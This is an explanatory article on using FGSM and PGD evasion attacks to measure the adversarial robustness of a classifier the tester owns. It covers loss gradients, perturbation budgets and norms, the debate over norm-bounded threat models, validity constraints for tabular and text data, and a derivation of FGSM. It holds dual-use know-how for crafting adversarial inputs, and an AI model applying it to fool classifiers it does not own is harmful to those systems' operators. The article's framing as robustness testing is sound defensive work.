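# FGSM and PGD evasion attacks: testing the adversarial robustness of a classifier you own

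## What an evasion attack on your own classifier measures

An evasion attack is a deliberate, usually small change to an input that makes a trained classifier give a wrong answer. The attacker changes only the input at test time and leaves the model's weights alone, whereas a poisoning attack tampers with the training data or the model itself. The standard examples come from image recognition, where someone changes a photograph's pixel values too slightly for a person to notice, and the network's answer changes from "dog" to "truck".

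FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) and PGD (projected gradient descent) are two common ways of finding such changes. Both use the model's weights to work out how to shift each input value to increase the model's error. Anyone with the weights can run either method, including the people who built the model.

Ordinary testing can completely miss a classifier's vulnerability to evasion attacks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports results for a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly, but 0% when an attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its full range.

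### From an input to a loss

A classifier is a function from a list of numbers to a class. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the input $x$ holds 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network turns them into logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$, one raw score for each of the $k$ classes. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

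$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the highest probability is the model's answer.

Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model did on an input whose correct class is $y$. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that class, $L = -\ln p_y$. Suppose a three-class model produces logits of 2, 1 and 0 for a picture whose correct class is the first. The probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the loss is 0.41. If a small change to the picture moves the logits to 1.2, 1.5 and 0.1, the probability of the correct class drops to 0.37, the second class becomes the prediction with 0.50, and the loss rises to 0.99.

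The loss does not always determine whether the classifier's answer is wrong. If the loss is below $\ln 2$, about 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the answer must be right. The answer must be wrong if the loss is above $\ln k$, which is about 2.30 for ten classes. Between those values, it can be either. An attack that raises the loss is therefore using it as a convenient proxy for misclassification.

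The loss depends on both the weights $\theta$ and the input $x$, so it has a gradient with respect to each. Training keeps the examples fixed and uses the weight gradient, $\nabla_\theta L$, to move the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An evasion attack instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, to move the input in the direction that raises the loss. For a CIFAR-10 image, the input gradient has 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one colour value increases. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, also computes the input gradient efficiently, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out when it introduced FGSM.

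### Two groups, two measures

Evasion attacks predate their use against deep networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research to 2004, when the first studies showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a linear filter. In 2013, two groups independently developed gradient-based attacks on more complex classifiers.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017). Each detector computes a score $g(x)$, which is positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. The researchers started with a malicious file and used gradient descent to make its score as low as possible, while keeping the modified file within a maximum distance of the original. They kept lowering the score after the file crossed the boundary, because a defender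 could catch a borderline file by adjusting the threshold slightly. They intended the method to help designers find a classifier's weaknesses before an adversary did.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came to the subject from a different direction. According to Biggio and Roli, they were trying to interpret what deep networks had learned, and they expected that changing a network's answer would take a visible change to the object or its background. The changes turned out to be almost invisible. They gave the altered inputs the name "adversarial examples", and they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce a chosen wrong label:

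$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l \ \text{ and } \ x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $l$ is the wrong label, $m$ is the number of input values, and $\lVert r \rVert_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change $r$.

Researchers still measure robustness in both ways. The first measure fixes a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed under a norm that suits the task, and takes the worst outcome inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, make this worst-case loss the basis of their analysis:

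$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of the data, $\delta$ is the change to the input and $\lVert \delta \rVert$ is its size under the chosen norm. For each input and its correct label, find the allowed change that raises the loss most, and then average those worst losses over the data. FGSM and PGD are both approximate methods for the maximisation inside the brackets. If $L$ simply counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of inputs on which the model can fail within the budget.

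The second measure is the average distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\min_{x' :\, f(x') \neq y} D(x, x')\right]$$

where $D$ is the chosen distance. The two are closely related. An image whose nearest adversarial example lies at a distance of 5/255 is safe under a budget of 4/255 and vulnerable under one of 8/255, so a full list of minimum distances would give the failure rate at every budget. Biggio and Roli nevertheless argue for the first approach in security work, since an attacker with room for a larger change has every reason to use it. In their view the minimum distance is better suited to studying how sensitive a model is.

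### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

An adversarial example is an input changed within the budget so that the model misclassifies it. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack at a stated budget. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 test images right and an attack then causes errors on 400 of those 950, clean accuracy is 95% and robust accuracy is 55%. The 50 images that the model got wrong before the attack count as errors in both measures.

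The owner would rather know the share of test images for which no adversarial example exists within the budget. Nobody can find this share by trying every possible perturbation. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image could only go up or down by $\varepsilon$, there would be $2^{3072}$ combinations, a number with 925 digits.

So the tester has to search for an adversarial example. Finding one proves that the model can be fooled near that image, and anyone can verify it by running the model on it, measuring the change and checking that the picture still shows a dog. A failed search doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, because the attack may have missed one. In the example above, the 400 successful attacks remain valid whatever anyone tries next, but a better attack may succeed on some of the 550 surviving images. The model's true robust accuracy on those 1,000 images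 is therefore 55% or lower.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) states the general rule that if an attack succeeds on a fraction $E_1$ of the inputs, at most $1 - E_1$ of them can be robust. A lower bound requires verification, a family of methods that try to prove that no allowed change to a given input alters the classifier's answer. Every input with such a proof is robust, so the share of proven inputs is a lower bound on the share of robust ones.

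*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) explains that a proof and a measured percentage also fail in different ways. One counterexample refutes a certificate for an input, but not a reported robust accuracy of 55%, which already allows for failures on 45% of the inputs. To challenge that figure, a critic has to run a stronger attack across the test set and measure a lower accuracy.

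Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that the loss measured under attack can only err by being too low, because a real attack can at best find the worst input. The loss on an ordinary held-out test set may be too high or too low by chance, and more test data makes it more precise. More data does not correct the bias in the loss under attack, which requires a better search for the worst input.

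A weak attack can make a classifier look far more robust than it is. Uesato and colleagues attacked several published defences with a method that does not need the model's gradients. PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10 classifiers, had 75% accuracy under the original style of evaluation and less than 10% under the new attack. Another defence, which removes noise from images before classification, fell from 75% to 0% on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. A third model had undergone adversarial training, which means it was trained on adversarial examples generated against it as it learned. It kept essentially all of its 47% accuracy. Before the stronger attack, this model had looked like the weakest of the three, although the comparison is rough because the datasets and budgets differed.

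Biggio and Roli describe an earlier case in which the security researchers Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own PDF malware detector in 2013. Their most aggressive strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suggested that the detector's complex nonlinear transformation was hard to invert. But that attack was suited to linear classifiers. Šrndić and Laskov later used the 2013 gradient attack, which they had co-authored, to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

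### Why owners attack their own models

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give three common reasons for running such tests.

One reason to run these attacks is that somebody may attack the system. Spammers, malware authors and advertisers trying to get past ad blockers all gain directly when a classifier fails. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation. An owner concerned only about attackers of this kind can learn from FGSM and PGD how much damage a small change could do, but has to test cropping and blurring separately.

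Another reason is reliability, with no attacker involved. Random testing is poor at finding rare faults. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion inputs. The chance that a million random trials will reveal the fault is

$$1 - \left(1 - 10^{-9}\right)^{10^6} \approx 0.0009995$$

or just under 0.1%. For an even chance of seeing it, the tester would need about 693 million trials. An attack goes looking for the fault instead, and if a capable one fails, that is some evidence that chance variation of the same kind and size will not cause an error either.

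Szegedy and colleagues' experiments show how much the direction of a change matters. They tested a small network trained on handwritten digits by adding random noise to the images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The noise caused no errors, so a tester who had tried nothing else would have called the network stable. Adversarial changes with an average size of only 0.058 caused an error on every image.

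The remaining reason is scientific. People recognise the altered images easily, so the gap between human and machine performance shows that a network with excellent test scores still does not process images as people do. Carlini and colleagues called this gap "astonishingly large" in 2019, though they noted that people who see an image only briefly can also be fooled by some adversarial examples. In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still found networks "nowhere near as robust as human vision". They offer a geometric explanation. The set of inputs that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class extends in roughly 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of that class occupy about 20. A region that extends in so many dimensions will pass close to almost any picture. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions tended to have higher robust accuracy, which fits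 the explanation but does not establish the cause.

Different reasons for testing a classifier can require quite different evaluations. Carlini and colleagues contrast a spam filter whose adversary cannot reach the model with a self-driving car's vision system, which is tested to find the worst that could happen.

### Why the test uses the weights

A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack uses at most the model's outputs. Most outside attackers are closer to the black-box case, so an owner might reasonably ask why the test should give the attacker full access to the model.

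Under Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century, a system should remain secure even when the adversary knows how it works. Only a small secret, such as an encryption key, may stay hidden. Carlini and colleagues add that the secret must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A network's weights make a poor secret because replacing them means retraining the model, and an attacker may not need the exact weights anyway. Biggio and colleagues described how an attacker could label some data by querying the target, train a substitute on it and attack the substitute. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples built against one model often fool another even without such queries. Examples built against one digit classifier caused errors 20.3% of the time on another with smaller layers.

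An owner can also compute the whole input gradient with one backward pass through the network. Someone who sees only the output probabilities could estimate it by changing one input value at a time, but a single gradient would take about 3,000 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 150,000 for a 224 by 224 colour image. NIST reports that better, more recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to produce an adversarial example. An owner doesn't need even those queries, because the gradient is directly available.

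White-box testing also applies to a wider range of attackers. If no adversarial example exists within the budget, no attacker can find one, whatever they know. A classifier that withstands a black-box attack, by contrast, may still fail against an attacker who obtains the weights. However, a failed white-box attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Some models have gradients that mislead the search, which is called gradient masking, and a black-box attack can then succeed where the white-box attack failed.

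## Deciding what the attacker may change

Before running an attack, the tester needs a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In FGSM and PGD, the attacker knows the classifier's weights, so the tester still has to decide the attacker's goal and the permitted changes. Carlini and colleagues treat these decisions as part of any robustness claim, because a claim without them is either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, if an owner says only that an image classifier is "robust", a critic could refute the claim by replacing a photograph of a dog with one of a truck and showing that the output changes.

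### The goal and the system under attack

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives the particular wrong label that the attacker wanted. If $f$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct class and $t$ the attacker's chosen class, the two goals are:

$$\text{untargeted: } f(x+\delta) \neq y \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } f(x+\delta) = t$$

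Every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, so a perfect untargeted search would succeed at least as often as a targeted one. In practice, untargeted searches sometimes succeed less often. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a classifier of network traffic with Boundary Attack, a method that needs only the predicted labels. It changed 68.8% of the predictions when any new label counted as success, and 73.7% when the goal was to make malicious traffic look benign. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this kind of result "hardness inversion" and take it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation.

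In security work, often only one kind of mistake matters. The owner of a malware detector worries about malicious programs that pass as benign, and may not care about the reverse. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) therefore attacked only examples somebody would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses, rejected loans and botnet traffic. The robust accuracy they report covers only those classes, so readers can't compare it directly with robust accuracy on a whole test set.

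The tester also has to decide which processing steps count as part of the system. A deployed image classifier may resize or denoise a picture before the network receives it, and may reject suspicious inputs afterwards. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking the whole defence end to end. A defence that uses random values can keep them secret if it draws new ones for each input. If it always adds the same random vector to the network's output, an attacker could recover that vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

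### Measuring the size of a change

A norm reduces the whole list of changes $\delta$ to one number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, and the L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

Suppose an input has four values and an attack changes them by 0.03, −0.01, 0 and 0.02. The L∞ size of this change is 0.03. Its L2 size is $\sqrt{0.0009 + 0.0001 + 0 + 0.0004}$, or about 0.037.

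The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ then defines a "ball" of permitted inputs around the original $x$:

$$B_\infty(x,\varepsilon) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}$$

$$B_2(x,\varepsilon) = \Big\{x' : \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2} \le \varepsilon\Big\}$$

The L∞ ball is a box in which each value can change by up to $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. Under L2, the limit applies to all the changes combined, so a large change to one value leaves less room to change the rest.

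A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by that amount, which gives a change with an L2 size of about 1.74. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, would move each value by only about 2.3 of the 255 pixel steps, but the attacker could also use all of it on a single colour value, moving it by half its range. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so a model can withstand every change under one budget and still fail under the other.

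Each pixel value in a valid image must also stay between 0 and 1. If a value is 0.98 and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, the attacker can lower it to about 0.949 but raise it only to 1. The permitted set is the part of the ball inside $[0,1]^m$.

Other data may need a different measure. For yes-or-no features, Carlini and colleagues suggest L0, which counts how many values the attacker changed.

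### The customary budgets

Most published tests on images use one of a few standard budgets. MNIST, the first dataset in the table, contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Norm | Budget on a 0–1 scale | Meaning on a 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.3 | up to 76.5 levels for each pixel |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | up to 8 levels for each colour value |
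| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | a total length of 127.5 levels |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 | up to 4 levels for each colour value |

These budgets are conventions, useful mainly for comparing results. None of them marks the point where an image changes meaning or a real attacker would stop. Mądry and colleagues, who used 0.3 for MNIST and 8 levels for CIFAR-10, wanted the permitted set to capture images that look alike, and they called for better notions of visual similarity. The MNIST budget is larger partly because digits are easy to read. According to Carlini and colleagues, people can often still recognise an MNIST digit under L∞ noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

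The same model can look robust or fragile depending on the attack budget. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a small MNIST network with a clean accuracy of 98.63% and attacked it with PGD at several L∞ budgets. Accuracy fell to 93.90% at a budget of 0.05, 75.14% at 0.10, 32.47% at 0.15 and 0.41% at 0.30. Robust accuracy therefore means little without the norm, budget and input scale. For example, an L∞ budget of 8 is modest if pixel values range from 0 to 255, but lets the attacker substitute any image if they range from 0 to 1.

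The budget also has an absolute limit. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can move every pixel value to the middle of the range and turn any picture into the same grey rectangle. The classifier has to give that rectangle the same answer every time, so if the test set has ten equally common classes, robust accuracy cannot be higher than 10%. A higher reported figure means the attack missed adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues point to a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, which reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 after testing against FGSM alone.

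MNIST has a similar limit under L2. Carlini and colleagues note that the median distance from a digit to the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9, so a claim that the typical adversarial example lies further away is not credible. Even half that distance can be too much, since Mądry and colleagues examined changes of L2 size 4.5 and thought some could confuse a person.

### The dispute over norm-bounded tests

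Gilmer and colleagues argue that norm-bounded tests have little to do with real attackers. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, had helped introduce FGSM four years earlier. According to the paper, Goodfellow and his colleagues had intended small-norm adversarial examples as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. They hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems, but by 2018 the best ones did not seem to.

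The critics' main evidence is a set of plausible attackers who have no reason to keep their changes small. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but the audience will put up with cropping or a thick border. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, with no original to stay close to. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make imperceptible changes and found no compelling case.

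Norms may not match what people see. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change in all the usual norms.

To show the consequences, they attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, which nobody had yet broken within its L∞ budget of 0.3. They changed only background pixels more than two pixels away from the bright strokes of the digit, and did not limit the size of the change. The digits remained readable, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. In a cruder attack, they drew a randomly oriented line across the image and typically needed six attempts to cause an error.

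An attacker might not need to change anything. In the paper's "test set attack", someone submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes lower clean accuracy, which makes this attack easier. Goodfellow partly dissented, arguing that the number of errors matters less in security than whether an attacker can easily find and repeat them, and that the right balance depends on how often attackers appear. One defended model's loss of clean accuracy would be worth accepting, by the paper's calculation, only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

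Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, defended norm-bounded tests a year later. They accept that the threat model is "highly limited" and that robustness within a norm does not imply robustness to more realistic attacks. But they argue that a precise budget makes a claim falsifiable, since anyone can measure a proposed counterexample. They also argue that a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models.

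The second argument is convincing when the real attacker can also make the small changes. A spammer who sends an image controls every pixel, so the spammer could send any adversarial example found within the budget. The argument is weaker when the attacker cannot set each input value freely, because the ball may then contain adversarial examples that nobody could produce. This problem is most obvious with inputs other than images.

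### Inputs that have to stay valid

A pixel can take any brightness regardless of its neighbours, but a table of network traffic has rules. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) gives negative byte counts and fractional packet counts as examples of what careless changes can produce. Simonetto and colleagues distinguish four kinds of rule:

- some features cannot change at all;
- values have upper and lower bounds;
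- a feature has a type, such as a whole number or one category from a list;
- features depend on one another, as a total depends on its parts.

If $\Omega$ stands for all these rules, the permitted changes are those that stay within the budget and also produce a valid record:

$$\Delta(x) = \{\delta : \lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \text{ satisfies } \Omega\}$$

Many studies enforce only some of the rules. The literature review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) counted 53 studies, and 33 of them considered which features an attacker can change. Only 13 dealt with all three of the review's categories: changeability, structure and relationships between features.

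Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, ran FGSM and PGD on phishing and network data without such rules. They had standardised the features, so their largest L∞ budget of 0.3 allowed each feature to move by 0.3 standard deviations, which is not comparable to 0.3 on an MNIST pixel. They defend the test as a realistic upper bound on what an attacker could do. The test does not establish that bound, because a real attacker may change a feature by more than the budget, and the attack may miss adversarial examples inside it. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, describe their own unconstrained results more carefully, as "model-space vulnerability", and do not present every altered record as traffic that somebody could send.

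Enforcing the rules can change the result completely. On one credit-scoring dataset, *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports that ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 46.6%, but the altered records violated the rules by a wide margin. In an earlier experiment on credit-scoring data, *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) counted an attack as successful only if the altered record was valid, and PGD never succeeded. After a solver repaired the altered records, the model classified them correctly. A version of PGD that penalised broken rules during the search succeeded on 9.85% of records.

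This success rate was low as much because the attack was weak as because the model was strong. Simonetto and colleagues improved the constrained search, partly by repairing the record after every step, and counted any invalid result as a failed attack. The older constrained PGD left the accuracy of one credit-scoring network unchanged at 68.3%, while the new version reduced it to 0.2%. But the new version had no effect on any of the five networks they tried on botnet data with 360 rules. Across their experiments, adding an evolutionary search, which needs no gradients, lowered accuracy by up to another 96.1 percentage points.

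Silva and colleagues found the same pattern with a classifier built from decision trees, which has no gradients for FGSM or PGD to use. HopSkipJump, an image attack that uses only predicted labels, changed 81.8% of the predictions on 1,000 network records, but some altered records had values as high as 247,739 in fields that allow only 0 and 1. When the researchers rounded the results to valid values after the attack, the rate fell to 42.9%. The same rounding reduced the rate for Boundary Attack, another image attack, from 68.8% to 9.4%. An attack designed for tables, which produced valid records from the start, changed 89.2% of predictions, so an owner who had tried only the two rounded image attacks would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

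The effect also appears with neural networks, although the evidence is limited. In a master's thesis, *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, Silva (2025) attacked a small network on 100 records. Requiring valid categories reduced the success rate of HopSkipJump from 100% to 0% and of a gradient-based attack from 13% to 2%.

Modified malware must, above all, still run and do its damage. Gilmer and colleagues explain that the changes need not be small, because malware authors can rewrite or encrypt almost all of the code while keeping its function. A test that permits only a few small changes to the detector's features may therefore include programs that would not work and leave out many that would.

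A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, but has to change text by replacing, adding or removing whole characters or words. A single replacement can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two attacks that swap words for synonyms and found that 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. When they set stricter limits on meaning and grammar to match people's judgements of altered sentences, the attacks' success rate dropped by more than 70 percentage points.

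Automatic checks can miss changes in meaning. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), an attack did well on automatic measures, but human raters judged that only 7% of a sample of its altered texts kept their original meaning, while 63% had changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. The attack used a language model to suggest replacement words that fitted the sentence, and some of these were antonyms.

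## FGSM: one step along the sign of the gradient

For a large neural network, it is usually too hard to find the change within an L∞ budget that raises the loss most, so FGSM approximates the loss as a linear function of the input. Under this approximation, the best change moves every input value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. FGSM computes the input gradient once to find these directions, then makes that change in a single step.

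### Deriving the step

Let $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ be the input gradient. For a small change $\delta$, the first-order approximation of the loss is:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The attacker cannot affect the first term on the right, so only the sum matters. The L∞ norm limits each $\delta_i$ separately, which means the attacker can maximise each term of the sum without regard to the others. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $\delta_i = +\varepsilon$, and if $g_i$ is negative, it is $-\varepsilon$. Either way the term adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$ to the loss. If $g_i$ is zero, the choice makes no difference, and FGSM leaves that value alone. The solution and the predicted rise in the loss are therefore:

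$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g) \qquad\qquad \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$$

The attack adds this change to the input and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The clipped input still maximizes the approximate loss over the permitted inputs, because the permitted values for each pixel form an interval and the clipped value is the end where that loss is highest.

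For an input with four values, a gradient of (2, −1, 0.5, 0) and a budget of 0.1, FGSM changes the input by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0). Under the linear approximation, this raises the loss by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. The third value changes as much as the first, although the loss is four times less sensitive to it, because the L∞ budget limits each value separately.

Under an L2 budget, all the changes share one allowance, so the attacker should spend more of it where the gradient is larger. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum cannot exceed $\lVert g\rVert_2\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, and it reaches that limit only when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $g$. The best step is the normalised gradient:

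$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

With the same gradient and an L2 budget of 0.1, the change is about (0.087, −0.044, 0.022, 0) and the predicted rise is 0.23. Clipping does more harm here because it shortens the change, and the attack does not use the leftover budget on other pixels.

The way the gradient is normalised has to match the norm that limits the perturbation. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, tested small MNIST networks with FGSM, with the L2 step and with a step that divides the gradient by its largest entry. The last step stays within the L∞ budget but moves only the most sensitive pixel by the full $\varepsilon$. In the four-value example, it would raise the approximate loss by 0.26, compared with 0.35 for FGSM. In the paper's tests on an undefended network, FGSM lowered accuracy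 by 23.2 percentage points, while the scaled gradient lowered it by only 5.5 at the same nominal budget.

The weaker step also made the networks trained against it look more robust than they were. When Ismalej and colleagues attacked each network with the method used in its training, the one trained on scaled gradients lost the least accuracy and so looked the most robust. Under FGSM at their largest budget, its accuracy fell 72.1 points from its clean level, compared with 32.6 points for a network trained on FGSM examples.

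### Aiming for a particular label

To push the model towards a chosen wrong class $t$, the attacker measures the loss against $t$ instead of the correct class and moves the input to lower it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give the formula:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

They set $t$ either to a random class or to the class that the network considers least likely.

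A single step often fails to produce a chosen target class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried it with randomly chosen target classes, searching over $\varepsilon$ for each image and counting a success however large the change. It reached the target for 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images, while repeated small steps reached it for 100%, 100% and 99%. A larger budget would not have helped where the single step failed, since no $\varepsilon$ worked for those images. The gradient at the original image did not point towards a region where the network gives the target label.

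The same single step did much better when any wrong label counted as a success. It worked on all 1,000 ImageNet images tested, with an average L∞ change of 0.004, or about one pixel level out of 255.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Some researchers had earlier suspected extreme nonlinearity or overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues designed FGSM partly to test the linearity explanation. If a network behaves much like a linear model, an attack that is optimal against linear models should also work against the network.

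Consider a linear score $z = w^\top x + b$, with $n$ inputs and weights whose average absolute size is $m$. A change $\delta$ moves the score by $w^\top\delta$. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker does best by moving each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, or against it to lower the score, which gives a total shift of:

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

Lecture notes from MIT derive the same result for linear regression. The largest change to any one input stays at $\varepsilon$ however many inputs there are, but the shift in the score grows with the number of inputs. Many changes that are each too small to notice can therefore add up to a large shift in the score.

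Suppose a classifier decides between two classes from an MNIST-sized image with 784 pixels. Every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and the budget is 0.1. The attack can move the score by:

$$784 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 3.92$$

If an image has a score of +2, the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ gives the correct class a probability of 0.88. After the attack, the score is −1.92 and the probability is 0.13, so the classifier gives the wrong answer. A budget of just over 0.051 is enough to push the score below zero.

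Random noise of the same size does almost nothing. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 according to a coin toss, most of the effects cancel. The average shift is zero, with a standard deviation of:

$$0.1 \times 0.05 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.14$$

Noise would have to move the score by more than 14 standard deviations to change the answer. When all weights have the same size, the attack moves the score $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as noise typically does, a factor of 28 for this image and about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

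The example leaves out clipping, which can matter on MNIST because most pixels are close to 0 or 1. If every pixel were exactly 0 or 1 and half of the attack's moves pointed outside the valid range, clipping would cancel those moves. The shift would be 1.96, and the score would end at +0.04, just on the correct side.

The formula also depends on the weights staying the same size as the input grows. If the average weight shrank in proportion to $1/n$, a larger image would not give the attacker a larger shift. So having many inputs does not by itself make a model fragile, but it does explain why a directed change is so much more effective than noise.

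Experiments on real networks partly support the linear approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one image of a 4 along the FGSM direction and recorded all ten logits. The logits followed nearly straight segments, and the network kept misclassifying the image over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. Carlini and Wagner later checked 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target logit changed almost linearly along the line between each image and its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9.

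The linear account may also explain why the same adversarial examples fool different models. If models trained on the same task learn similar weights, a change aligned with one model's weights should also align with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial examples against a deep network and tested them on a linear softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same class 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is much less linear and is confident only near learned centre points, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linear behaviour does not account for all the shared mistakes. A rival explanation attributes them to features of the data that predict the class well but are easy to disturb.

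### Exact for logistic regression, approximate for deep networks

Logistic regression turns a linear score into a probability for one of two classes. With labels $y$ of −1 and +1, the margin is $y(w^\top x + b)$, which is positive when the answer is correct. The loss is:

$$L = \ln\left(1 + e^{-y(w^\top x + b)}\right)$$

This loss is curved, but it always rises when the margin falls. The worst permitted change is therefore the one that lowers the margin most, which is $\delta = -\varepsilon\,y\,\text{sign}(w)$. The input gradient of the loss is $-y\,w$ times a positive number, so FGSM produces exactly this change. It finds the worst case at any budget, even with clipping.

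For this model, an unsuccessful attack is a proof. Leaving clipping aside, the smallest margin the attacker can reach is:

$$y(w^\top x + b) - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The true robust accuracy is the fraction of test inputs for which this number is positive, so the owner doesn't need a stronger attack to measure it.

The result does not hold even for a linear model once there are three or more classes, because the loss depends on several score differences and the best direction can change as the input moves. The owner can still get an exact answer by checking each wrong class $j$ separately. If the correct class's score exceeds class $j$'s by more than $\varepsilon\lVert w_y - w_j\rVert_1$, no permitted change can make class $j$ overtake it.

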